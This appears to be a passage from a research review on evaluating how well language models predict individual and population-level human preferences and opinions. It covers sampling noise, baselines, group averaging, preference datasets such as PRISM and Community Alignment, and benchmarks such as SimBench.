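The second term is the noise floor. For p = 0.6 and n = 5 it is 0.24/5 = 0.048, so a model that predicts exactly 0.6 still gets an average squared error of 0.048. Without sampling noise, a model would have to miss the true share by 22 percentage points to get the same error. Five raters is not unusually few, since the three human-rated datasets that Halpern and colleagues used averaged 3.5, 4.0 and 7.6 raters per pair of replies.

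Halpern and colleagues also prove that, over a whole dataset, the expected score is the true error plus a constant that is the same for every model. Comparisons between models on the same data are therefore still fair on average, but the absolute scores are too high, and scores from datasets with different numbers of raters are not comparable. An evaluator with at least two raters per item can estimate this constant by averaging s(1 − s)/(n − 1) over the items, then subtract it from the score.

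Absolute distances have no such simple correction, and with few raters they can favour overconfident predictions. If 60% of people prefer A and only one rater judges the item, a model that correctly predicts 0.6 is off by 0.48 on average, while a model that predicts 1 is off by 0.40. With squared error, the correct prediction does better, averaging 0.24 against 0.40. This may help explain why, on two of four datasets with few raters per item, Sorensen and Choi got better development scores by mixing their predicted distribution with their single best guesses for each rater, which made the distribution more extreme.

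Noise in people's ratings also limits how high a correlation can be. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares predictions with people's ratings of how safe a street looks in a photograph. Two raters differed by 1.17 points on average, and the reliability of a single rating was 0.138. By the standard formula, even a perfect prediction of the population's average rating would correlate at about 0.37 with one rater's scores, 0.67 with the average of five raters and 0.94 with the average of fifty.

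### More items or more raters?

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 ratings could collect one rating on each of 1,000 items or 100 ratings on each of ten. The better choice depends on the claim. When the goal is an average over items, such as how good a system's translations are, the variance of the result is roughly

(variance between items)/N + (variance between raters)/(N × K),

for N items with K raters each. The budget fixes N × K, so more items reduce the first part and leave the second unchanged. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found this pattern in practice: rankings of systems were consistently more stable when evaluators collected one rating for each document than when they collected two ratings for half as many.

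A single rating per item gives very little information for testing whether a model predicts how people split on that item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated comparisons between an ideal model and a slightly worse one. For many common metrics, five to ten ratings per item were too few to separate the models reliably. With a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could work better than fewer.

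Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings instead and created the worse model by randomly altering 30% of the answers. One of their datasets contains 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. Detecting the worse model took 1,000 ratings (100 on each of ten conversations) with a metric that compares the full spread of ratings, and 5,000 (40 per conversation) with accuracy against the most common label. But on a dataset of social media comments, accuracy worked best with one rating per comment. Although ten conversations can be enough to tell two models apart, they are far too few to represent what people ask chatbots about.

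Pandita and colleagues also show that it matters who gave the ratings. One strict rater who judges twenty comments provides less evidence than twenty raters who judge one each. For the social media comments, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 once the simulation accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments.

### Baselines and ceilings

A score of 90% means little unless we know what a model could score without knowing anything about the person, and the best score any model could achieve. The item-mean baseline provides the first number by predicting the average answer to each question for every person. Suppose the average answers to two questions are 20 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each person's answers are about ten points from those averages. If accuracy is 100 minus the error, the baseline scores about 90. Its predictions also correlate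 strongly with each person's answers, because everyone answers the second question higher.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of human respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six reported the item-mean baseline, which predicts the average human answer to each question for everyone. Ahn and colleagues suggest subtracting that average from both the predictions and the real answers, then squaring the correlation between the results. The baseline's predictions all become zero after the subtraction, so there is nothing to correlate. The measure misses errors in the size of differences between people, so a model that predicts each person's difference from the average at half its true size still gets a perfect score.

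Another test is to shuffle the predictions for each question among the participants. The predicted distribution stays the same, so any part of the score that remains after shuffling is not evidence that the model can tell participants apart.

The human ceiling is meant to show how accurately any model could predict a person's answers. Researchers usually estimate it from how often people repeat their own answers or how often two raters agree, but neither is a true upper limit. If 62% of people prefer one reply, two random people agree only 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²), while a model that always picks the majority's choice agrees with 62% of people. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap in data where several people judged which of two statements better fit a description. Two judgements of the same pair matched 75.2% of the time, while a system called JEV matched 80.1% of judgements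 and the best possible scorer could have matched 87.1%.

How often a person repeats their own answer can understate the ceiling on a model's accuracy. Someone who prefers A on 80% of occasions gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts A for that person is right 80% of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) also found that an informal human ceiling changed substantially with the choice of estimator.

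Some researchers divide a model's score by the ceiling, the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Ahn and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues, whose simulated people reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own two weeks later. A ratio like this is hard to interpret without the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts 68% of answers correctly, people repeat 80% of theirs, and guessing the most common answer to each question is right 64% of the time. The model's ratio is 85%, but guessing gets 80% with no information about any individual. The model has covered only (68 − 64)/(80 − 64) = 25% of the distance from the baseline to the ceiling.

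Dividing by how often participants repeat their own answers also makes a model look better when people are less consistent. If participants had repeated only 70% of their answers, the same model would have scored 97%. Evaluators can avoid these problems by reporting the raw score, the baseline and the ceiling together.

### Averages and groups

The way an evaluator averages scores can change which model scores higher. Suppose 900 people belong to a large group and 100 to a small one. Model X predicts 80% of choices correctly in the large group and 50% in the small one, while model Y predicts 76% in both. Model X scores higher if the evaluator averages over people (77% to 76%), but model Y scores higher if the evaluator weights the two groups equally (76% to 65%).

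| | Average over all people | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 77% | 65% | 50% |
| Model Y | 76% | 76% | 76% |

The average over all people estimates how often the model will be right if its future users resemble the sample. It can almost completely hide a failure in a small group. Averaging over groups gives each group equal weight, but the result then depends on how the groups are defined. For example, splitting the large group in two would raise model X's average from 65% to 70% without changing any predictions.

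The worst group's score shows a failure that good results in other groups could hide in an average, but it is the most sensitive to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of 20 groups of 50 people, the lowest measured score would be about 58% on average. An evaluator who reports only that number would wrongly conclude that the model treats one group unfairly.

Reports should therefore give the number of people behind each group score and a confidence interval. A measured accuracy of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 83% with 50 people and 67% to 73% with 1,000. If each person contributes several answers, the interval also has to account for that, because answers from the same person are not independent.

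Sampling noise in small groups nearly led Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) to a false conclusion in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*. They asked models to predict how Americans with up to three given traits, such as race, party and religion, had answered survey questions. To measure the noise, they randomly split each real group in half and compared the halves. The average total variation distance between halves was 0.079 for groups defined by one trait, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. The models' predictions appeared worst for rare combinations such as Republican atheists, where the error was 0.277. But Rennard and Xypolopoulos attributed 0.099 of that error to sampling noise, which left 0.178, less than the average for common combinations.

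That subtraction is only approximate, because total variation distances do not add up as squared errors do. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also checked groups of at least 100 people, where noise matters less, and again found no sign that rare combinations were harder to predict. Wu and Bodhwani suggest comparing results for broad and narrow groups on the same questions. They also suggest using information from larger groups to stabilise estimates for small ones, as long as the evaluator states the assumptions.

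### The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition

The research competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe used four datasets, on irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. On the irony and sentence-inference datasets, the organisers scored predicted distributions (Task A) by Manhattan distance and predictions for individual raters (Task B) by error rate. On the sarcasm and paraphrase datasets, which have ordered scales, they used earth mover's distance for Task A and the absolute difference divided by the length of the scale for Task B. Earlier editions had used cross-entropy, a form of log loss, but the organisers dropped it after Giulia Rizzi, one of the organisers, and colleagues showed in 2024 that it behaved counterintuitively.

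Fifteen teams submitted predictions, and eleven attempted Task B. The organisers ranked the systems on each dataset, treating statistically indistinguishable results as ties, and then averaged the ranks. A team that skipped a dataset received the random-guessing score for it.

| System | Average rank, distributions | Average rank, individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| DeMeVa | 2.75 | 2 |
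| twinhter | 3 | 3.25 |
| McMaster | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| BoN Appetit | 4.75 | 5 |
| Most frequent answer or distribution | 7.25 | 4.75 |

The same system, Sorensen and Choi's Opt-ICL, won both tasks, and the next three places were also the same. Two facts weaken this as evidence that systems good at predicting individual raters are also good at predicting how a group splits. First, the top three systems all predicted individual raters and then combined those predictions into a distribution, as Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*. Second, the target in Task A was the split among the few people who had rated each item, often four to six, so knowing those particular people helped in a way it would not for a wider population.

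The difference between predicting distributions and predicting individual judgements is clearer on the irony dataset. PromotionGo, which did not model individual raters, tied with Opt-ICL for first place on distributions, with Manhattan distances of 0.428 and 0.422 respectively. BoN Appetit's system predicted distributions better than the simple baseline, with a distance of 0.466 against 0.518, but it got 41.4% of individual judgements wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent answer. Only Opt-ICL did significantly better on individual judgements than always giving the most frequent answer, with an error rate of 28.9%.

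Sampling noise makes the remaining errors on distributions hard to judge. If 60% of a population sees irony in an item and five random people rate it, even a perfect prediction of the population's split will differ from the raters' split by an average Manhattan distance of 0.33. The paraphrase and sentence datasets had only 50 test items each, which made ties more likely. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions about new people.

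## Which datasets record who preferred what?

To test individual accuracy, an evaluator has to know which rater made each judgement. Many datasets for training chatbots omit this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of HH, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. HH contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 raters, about 28 of whom made most of the comparisons, but it does not show which rater made each one.

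The evaluator also needs several judgements from each rater, some to show the model and others to test its predictions. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) excludes any dataset with too few ratings per person for both uses. If a model predicts 70% of one rater's choices correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points with 19 choices and 11 points with 67. Averaging over many raters can give a precise overall score, but it reveals little about any one rater.

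More judgements per rater may help with testing models more than with training them. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found no significant link between the number of training labels a rater had provided and how well models predicted that rater. It also found that raters who agreed with others were easier to predict. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a dataset needs enough people with unpopular opinions, as well as many judgements from each person.

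Measuring population calibration requires several raters per item and knowing how they were recruited. A random sample of ten residents would estimate the city's 62% share with a margin of error of about 30 points, and a larger sample doesn't help if everyone in it comes from the cycling club.

Finally, the candidate answers have to differ in substance, because people can choose only among the replies they see.

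Few datasets have all of these features. Opinion surveys come closest, but they record people's views on issues rather than which chatbot reply they prefer.

### Opinion surveys

Pollsters recruit people from a defined population and ask thousands of them the same question. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions about American life and politics from 15 Pew Research Center polls. Each poll has about a hundred questions, and the data include each respondent's answers, demographic details and survey weight, which corrects for uneven recruitment. If people over 65 make up 10% of respondents but 20% of the population, each of them counts twice as much as in a simple average.

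Santurkar and colleagues used the individual answers to calculate shares for the whole country and for 60 demographic groups. An evaluator could also hide one of a respondent's answers and ask a model to predict it from the others. All the respondents live in the United States.

SubPOP is larger but contains only the share of each group that chose each answer, so researchers cannot use it to test predictions about a person. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built it from 3,229 questions in other Pew polls and 133 in the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. It has about 70,000 records, each showing how one group answered one question. They trained models on the Pew questions and tested them on the other survey, so a model could not succeed just by learning one pollster's style.

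GlobalOpinionQA has the same limitation at the level of countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built the dataset from 2,203 questions in Pew's international surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs around the world. It records the share of a country's respondents who chose each answer. These shares show how much people in a country disagree, but not whether they divide by age, religion or anything else.

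*WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) keeps the individual answers from the same World Values Survey. It contains about 93,000 people's answers to 239 questions about values, along with up to 42 facts about each person. The training set has 70% of the people, and the rest are divided between the validation and test sets, so models are tested on people they have not seen.

To reduce the computation needed for testing, Zhao and colleagues also built a small set with 36 questions and 46 groups, defined by continent, education and whether people live in a city. It has five answers per group for each question, too few to estimate how opinion in the group is split. Pooling the groups gives more answers but weights them equally regardless of size, so the result describes an artificial population. An evaluator who wants the real shares needs the full data.

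Zhang and colleagues asked people in five countries to choose between chatbot replies that reflected different values, and found large differences within each country. The two dimensions of values that they tested, which came from the World Values Survey, explained little of the variation between countries. A model that predicts a country's survey answers well might therefore still be wrong about which replies people in that country prefer.

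### Safety, values and group statements

DICES is a pair of chatbot safety datasets with unusually many raters per conversation. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The larger dataset has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. The smaller dataset, which Pandita and colleagues resampled, has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans.

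Every rater in the smaller dataset judged every conversation, so an evaluator can test predictions about individual raters and about how they split. But the raters said whether a conversation was unsafe, not which reply they preferred. They judged each conversation only once, so the data do not show how a person's view changed from turn to turn. Aroyo and colleagues aimed to recruit equal numbers from twelve combinations of age and ethnicity, which makes the groups easier to compare but does not reflect their shares of the American population.

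They also removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Those cases are fairly clear, but stricter filtering could remove people with real but unsteady opinions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much raters' judgements varied within a theme in another dataset, PluriHarms. Most raters were more consistent than random answers would be, but consistency varied gradually, with no clear break between good and bad raters. Any cutoff researchers choose changes the reference population.

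ValuePrism is much larger, but most of it came from a language model rather than human raters. For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 list values, rights and duties relevant to 31,000 situations that people had written. For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", these include honesty and the friend's well-being. Three human checkers unanimously approved 91% of the items they saw, which shows that the items were reasonable but not how many people would put honesty first.

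ValuePrism records disagreement in a separate study, in which 613 people made 31,000 judgements about 683 items in 100 situations, or about 45 judgements per item and 50 per person. Sorensen and colleagues sought out people from marginalised groups, so the overall shares do not describe a national population. They found no significant differences between demographic groups, though this does not prove that the groups agree.

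The Habermas data come from experiments on group deliberation reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). The studies involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. Participants wrote their opinions on a policy question, a language model drafted statements that the group might endorse, and the participants judged the drafts. A model can therefore use a person's written opinion to predict that person's judgement. But each draft was written for one group, and about five judgements are too few to show how people across the country would divide over it.

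### PRISM

PRISM records people's choices in their own conversations with language models. In late 2023, 1,500 people completed a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted chatbots to behave, then talked to a selection of 21 language models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that the researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, with 27,172 messages from participants and 68,371 scored replies.

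Participants scored each reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it, so people would not try to match their earlier scores. Unlike a simple choice, the slider shows how strongly someone prefers a reply. The numbers are harder to compare between people, because one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 90. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing only scores the same person gave to competing replies.

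Only the chatbot with the highest opening score continues the conversation, and ties are broken at random. At least 53% of the 68,371 scores come from later turns, since four replies to each opening message would account for at most 32,044.

This rule affects who judges a model after the first turn. Suppose half the participants rate a chatbot's first reply 90 and continue with it, while the other half rate it 30 and continue with another. If nobody's opinion changes, the chatbot's average score rises from 60 on the first turn to 90 on the second, because only the participants who liked it are still rating it. Chance has the opposite effect, since a chatbot may win the first turn with an unusually good reply and then score lower, even though the participant's tastes are the same.

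The rule also narrows the choice, because someone who picks a blunt chatbot on the first turn then compares two replies from that chatbot and may never again choose between blunt and gentle ones. The researchers found that later replies were more similar and that their scores differed less. An evaluator can still test whether a model predicts which of the two replies a person scored higher, given the conversation so far. In the follow-up study, PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues kept the wider choice by having participants continue with all four chatbots.

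PRISM's samples meant to represent national populations are much smaller than its full sample. The researchers recruited 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States, using quotas for age, gender and ethnicity from simplified census data. These samples still differed from recent census figures in some ways, and the researchers corrected only some of the differences. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate country studies, balanced by gender where possible. The often-quoted figure of 75 countries counts participants' countries of birth. All participants spoke English and came from an online platform for paid studies, and the full sample leans white, Western and educated.

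Even the census-matched samples cannot show how people split over a particular pair of replies, because each message has only one rater. Some participants asked nearly the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious people who asked whether God exists. But the models answered each person separately, so the participants did not all judge the same replies.

PRISM is more useful for estimating how often a population would choose a particular model, averaged over the topics people raised. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of winning the first turn. Comparisons between groups are less certain because people chose their own topics. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, for example, so a difference in their ratings could reflect the subject rather than their tastes. The models were also told to keep replies to 50 words or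 fewer, so there is little evidence about how people judge longer answers.

### Community Alignment

Another problem with datasets such as PRISM, Zhang and colleagues argue, is that the candidate replies are too similar. They first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose between four replies. For most requests, the researchers had selected replies that differed on one of two dimensions, either traditional versus secular values or security versus self-expression. For someone struggling with a loss, for example, one reply might appeal to faith and another to the time that healing takes.

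People's choices varied widely in every country, but 21 language models mostly gave secular, self-expressive replies in English. Zhang and colleagues found that 59% of people leaned further towards tradition or security than any of the models did. These people may still have liked some replies, since people also care about accuracy and style.

Collecting more independent replies from the same model did not help much. With four replies, an average of only 15% of requests got at least one traditional reply. Asking a model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values" raised the average to 60%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

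They then tested whether this mattered for training. GPT-4o picked the more traditional of two replies to each of PRISM's opening messages, and they trained a small version of Meta's Llama model on those choices. GPT-4o judged the model's answers more traditional than those it gave before this training 56% of the time with PRISM's original replies and 81% with the deliberately varied ones, where 50% would mean no change.

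The experiment supports the claim that similar candidates can hide a preference, because the same judge made the choices and tested the result. It doesn't show what real people prefer, since GPT-4o stood in for them throughout. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment is weaker evidence for their solution than for the problem, because they tested only two dimensions of values.

The Community Alignment dataset, built with the new sampling method, contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Each choice is between four replies, and a conversation lasts two to four turns. The median person made 67 choices in 26 conversations, compared with 19 choices in six conversations in PRISM. People explained 44% of their choices in their own words, and about two thirds of the choices are in languages other than English.

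Unlike PRISM, Community Alignment includes 2,582 opening prompts for which at least ten people judged the same set of replies. Ten people are too few to pin down how preferences split on one prompt, but across thousands of prompts their choices can show whether a model's predicted splits are right on average. This check is possible only for the first turn, because participants wrote their own messages after that. The shared prompts also exclude politics, health, hate speech and misinformation, which removes many of the subjects on which people disagree most.

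A data-labelling company recruited the participants separately from the 15,000 people in the representative survey. It aimed to match the people who use generative AI in each country but missed many of its targets. In India, 69% of participants were men. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software, and everyone had to know some English. The researchers removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks.

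They then selected a subset of 2,215 people whose mix of ages, genders and ethnicities was within ten percentage points of the targets. This subset is better for estimating shares, but it does not correct for education or politics. In France, for example, 48% of the subset had at least started a graduate degree. The 15,000-person survey is stronger evidence about national populations because about 1,000 people per country judged each request, but it covers only 60 requests and a single turn.

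Deliberately varying the replies also changes what the preference shares measure. If an ordinary chatbot rarely gives a traditional answer, the share of people who choose one from a varied set does not predict how people would divide over the replies they normally see.

### Invented users

Some researchers create users instead of recruiting them. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, used American census data to generate 1,586 fictional people with detailed profiles. A language model then judged pairs of replies as each of them would, producing 317,200 judgements, or 200 per person. In *PersonalLLM* (2024), Zollo, Siah and colleagues built users from ten existing reward models. A user's score for reply y to question x is a weighted sum:

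score(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀R₁₀(x, y)

Each R is one reward model's score, and the weights w differ from user to user. The dataset has 10,402 questions with eight replies each, so every user can rank every set of replies.

Invented users are useful for testing methods because the researcher knows their preferences exactly. The researcher can measure how many choices a method needs to recover a user's weights, or check whether it still works for a user with rare tastes. With real people, a wrong prediction could reflect a bad method, a careless answer or a change of mind.

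But simulated users cannot show how common a preference is, because the designers determine that. In PersonalLLM, users mostly agree when they all weight the reward models nearly equally, and disagree more when each user has one dominant reward model. PERSONA takes its demographic shares from real data, but its preferences are a language model's predictions of what such people want. If the model predicts that all older residents oppose car-free streets, a simulated city will misrepresent their views even if it has the right number of older residents. Wu and Bodhwani likewise warn against treating a synthetic persona as equivalent to a measured population.

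The table compares the datasets. For ValuePrism, it covers only the study with 613 people.

| Dataset | People | Items | Raters per item | Turns | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Thousands per poll | 1,498 questions | Thousands | None | US national and group shares; individuals' survey answers |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Country totals only | 2,556 questions | Varies by country | None | Country shares |
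| SubPOP | Group totals only | 3,362 questions | Varies by group | None | Shares within US groups |
| WorldValuesBench | About 93,000 | 239 questions | Up to about 93,000 | None | Individuals' survey answers; group shares |
| DICES, larger set | 173 | 990 conversations | 60–70 | Up to 5, judged once | Individual safety judgements; splits among these raters |
| DICES, smaller set | 104 after checks | 350 conversations | 104 | Up to 5, judged once | Individual safety judgements; splits among these raters |
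| ValuePrism | 613 | 683 values, rights and duties | About 45 | None | Agreement with stated values in this sample |
| Habermas data | 5,734 | Draft group statements | About 5 | None with a chatbot | Individual judgements of statements |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 messages | 1 | 3.4 on average | Individual choices, including later turns; UK and US popularity of models |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 choices | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 2–4 | Individual choices; average accuracy of predicted splits on the first turn |
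| PERSONA | 1,586 invented | 3,868 prompts | Simulated | 1 | Whether a method recovers simulated preferences |
| PersonalLLM | Any number, invented | 10,402 questions | Simulated | 1 | Whether a method recovers known preferences |

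## How well do models predict the spread of opinion in a population?

The same language model can give very different predictions of how opinion divides in a population, depending on how researchers extract them. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 predict how groups of people answered survey questions. The total variation distance between its predictions and the real answers averaged 0.229 when the model stated percentages and 0.550 when the researchers used the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. Predicting an equal share for every answer would have given a distance of 0.363.

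### Three ways to extract a distribution

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a survey question has answers labelled A to D, researchers can read off the probabilities of those four letters.

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers. In a simulated survey, each request usually describes a different person, so differences between the descriptions add to the spread of answers.

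The remaining method is to ask the model to state the percentages, such as "A: 62%, B: 38%".

Token probabilities and repeated sampling both largely measure how likely the model itself is to give each answer. If the prompt stays the same and the model replies with a single letter, enough replies at the standard sampling setting will reproduce the letter probabilities. When a model is asked to state what percentage of people would choose each answer, it describes other people instead, and it can describe a divided population correctly even if it always picks the same answer itself.

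Meister and colleagues told models a biased coin's chance of landing heads, then asked them to simulate a flip. The models' token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the chance in the prompt. They came much closer when the models stated the probability or wrote out 30 flips in one reply.

Much of the discrepancy comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 models on American census data, with questions such as whether a person with a given age and job earned more than $50,000. The base models' token probabilities overstated the uncertainty, while the instruction-tuned models' were overconfident. Asking the tuned models for a numerical probability improved their calibration substantially but made them slightly worse at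 ranking people.

Later work also supports asking models for percentages. On one of the two surveys in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models' error against the human distribution was 0.011 to 0.023 when they stated a distribution and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a similar contrast for air travel. Llama-3.3-70B's answers barely varied when it was asked repeatedly for one destination, but it listed 34 or 35 destinations when asked for a distribution. That comparison shows that the two outputs differ, but not that the longer list is more accurate.

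### GPT-4 and human guessers

Meister and colleagues used contentious questions from OpinionQA, questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries disagree, and a new dataset about books. For the new dataset, 346 people each read summaries of 26 books and rated how likely they were to read each one.

The researchers steered the models towards a group in two ways. In persona steering, they told the model to answer as a member of the group, such as Democrats. In steering by examples, they added the group's real answers to the five most similar questions. The examples improved predictions for every model except GPT-3.5. They also reduced caricature. With only a persona, simulated Democrats had a 25% chance of being "very likely" to read a book, compared with 12% among real Democrats.

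Crowd workers then estimated the same shares for the American opinion questions and the books. The mean total variation distance was 0.204 when GPT-4 stated percentages, 0.237 when it sampled answers and 0.250 for the crowd workers. For the sampling figure, GPT-4 wrote each sequence of 30 answers in a single reply, not in response to 30 separate requests. Sequences that short give coarse estimates, and even 30 random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average across the three datasets.

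Matching the accuracy of people who guess others' opinions is a weak standard. Meister and colleagues point out that people are poor at predicting the opinions of the other political party, and that nobody would trust a survey whose participants had guessed what others think. A second sample of real respondents would set a much harder standard, because its answers would differ from the first sample's only by chance.

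### SimBench

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests a much wider range of behaviour. It combines 20 datasets, whose participants come from more than 130 countries. Some questions ask people to choose an action, as in gambles and moral dilemmas. Others ask them to describe themselves, judge something such as a joke, or answer a factual question. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 questions answered by a dataset's whole population. The other has 6,343 cases about groups with one trait in common, such as people aged 30 to 49.

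The score compares a model's error with the error of giving every answer an equal share:

Score = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, equal shares))

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction of equal shares scores 0. For car-free streets, the 62–38 split is 12 points from an even split. A model that predicts 56% is off by 6 points and scores 50, while a model that predicts 80% is off by 18 points and scores −50. Dividing by each question's own distance would mean dividing by nearly zero when people are split almost evenly, so Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset.

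The best of the 45 models tested date from early 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80, which means its error was about 40% lower than that of a guess that gives every answer an equal share. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 34.5, most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which is worse than the equal-shares guess. Larger models generally did better. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, to 39.46, when it reasoned first.

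Models did best on ordinary opinion surveys and worse on gambles and moral dilemmas. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, and on ratings of jokes, even the best models often scored worse than a guess that gives every answer an equal share.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They sorted questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people divide equally between the answers. Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, and above an entropy of about 0.8, tuning lowered scores. With two answers, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of roughly 76–24. The car-free streets question has an entropy of 0.96, so tuning tends to make predictions worse on questions like it.

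The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of tuning was −0.942. This correlation is between averages over bins of questions, which hide the variation between individual questions.

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by what each kind of training rewards. Pretraining heavily penalizes a base model for giving low probability to text that people write, so the model learns to cover every common view. Preference training rewards concentrating on the highest-scoring answers. Their statistical breakdown attributes a loss of 1.74 points to the narrower spread of tuned models' predictions, and a gain of 6.46 points to other effects of tuning, probably better instruction-following. However, the base models' scores came from token probabilities and the tuned models' from stated percentages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

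Among eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.939 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects. The correlation was 0.71 with chatbot popularity and 0.48 with advanced mathematics. This suggests that broad knowledge helps a model predict opinion, but eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the MMLU-Pro correlation runs from about 0.69 to 0.99 and overlaps the interval for mathematics.

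Predictions for specific groups were worse than predictions for the general population on the same questions. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious people are (9.91 points), followed by political affiliation or ideology (4.97) and religious affiliation (4.83). It was smallest for gender (1.24) and age (1.50). Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so the drop on a typical question is probably smaller.

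### Opinion in 66 countries

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models' answers to 144 World Values Survey questions with people's answers. The score for each question was 1 minus the earth mover's distance divided by its maximum for that question, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.8621, across 66 countries and regions.

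That score is less impressive than it looks, because an uninformed guess can also score well. If answers on a four-point scale split 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, guessing 25% for each answer would score 0.87. The models also gave one set of percentages per question without being told which country to predict, so the average measures how close their default answers are to each country's opinions, not how well they can predict the opinions of a country they are asked about.

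DeepSeek-R1's default answers were closest to opinion in the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and furthest from opinion in Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Liu and colleagues found that for most countries, a simple baseline, the average of human opinion across countries, was closer to people's answers than the model was.

Telling the model which country to represent improved the match with that country's answers. GPT-5's score for China rose from 0.835 to 0.895 with a persona, and to 0.904 with examples of Chinese answers and a prompt in Chinese. Across models, countries and steering methods, switching to the local language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. Durmus and colleagues found no such benefit in 2023, but they tested a single model and used token probabilities.

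### Newer models as simulated populations

Most tests of 2026 models sample one answer per simulated person instead of asking the model for percentages, so they provide little evidence of how accurate those percentages would be.

In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) simulated social science experiments with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The simulated participants' answers varied too little, which makes experimental effects look too large. Researchers often measure an effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. If a message shifts real people's average answer by half a point and the standard deviation is 1, d is 0.5. If simulated people shift by the same amount but have a standard deviation of only 0.2, d is 2.5.

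Across 25 effects from eight studies, the frontier models' estimates of the effect size, d, were off by 1.25 to 3.90 on average. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. A model that Ye and colleagues trained on human data, including published averages and spreads, was off by 0.22.

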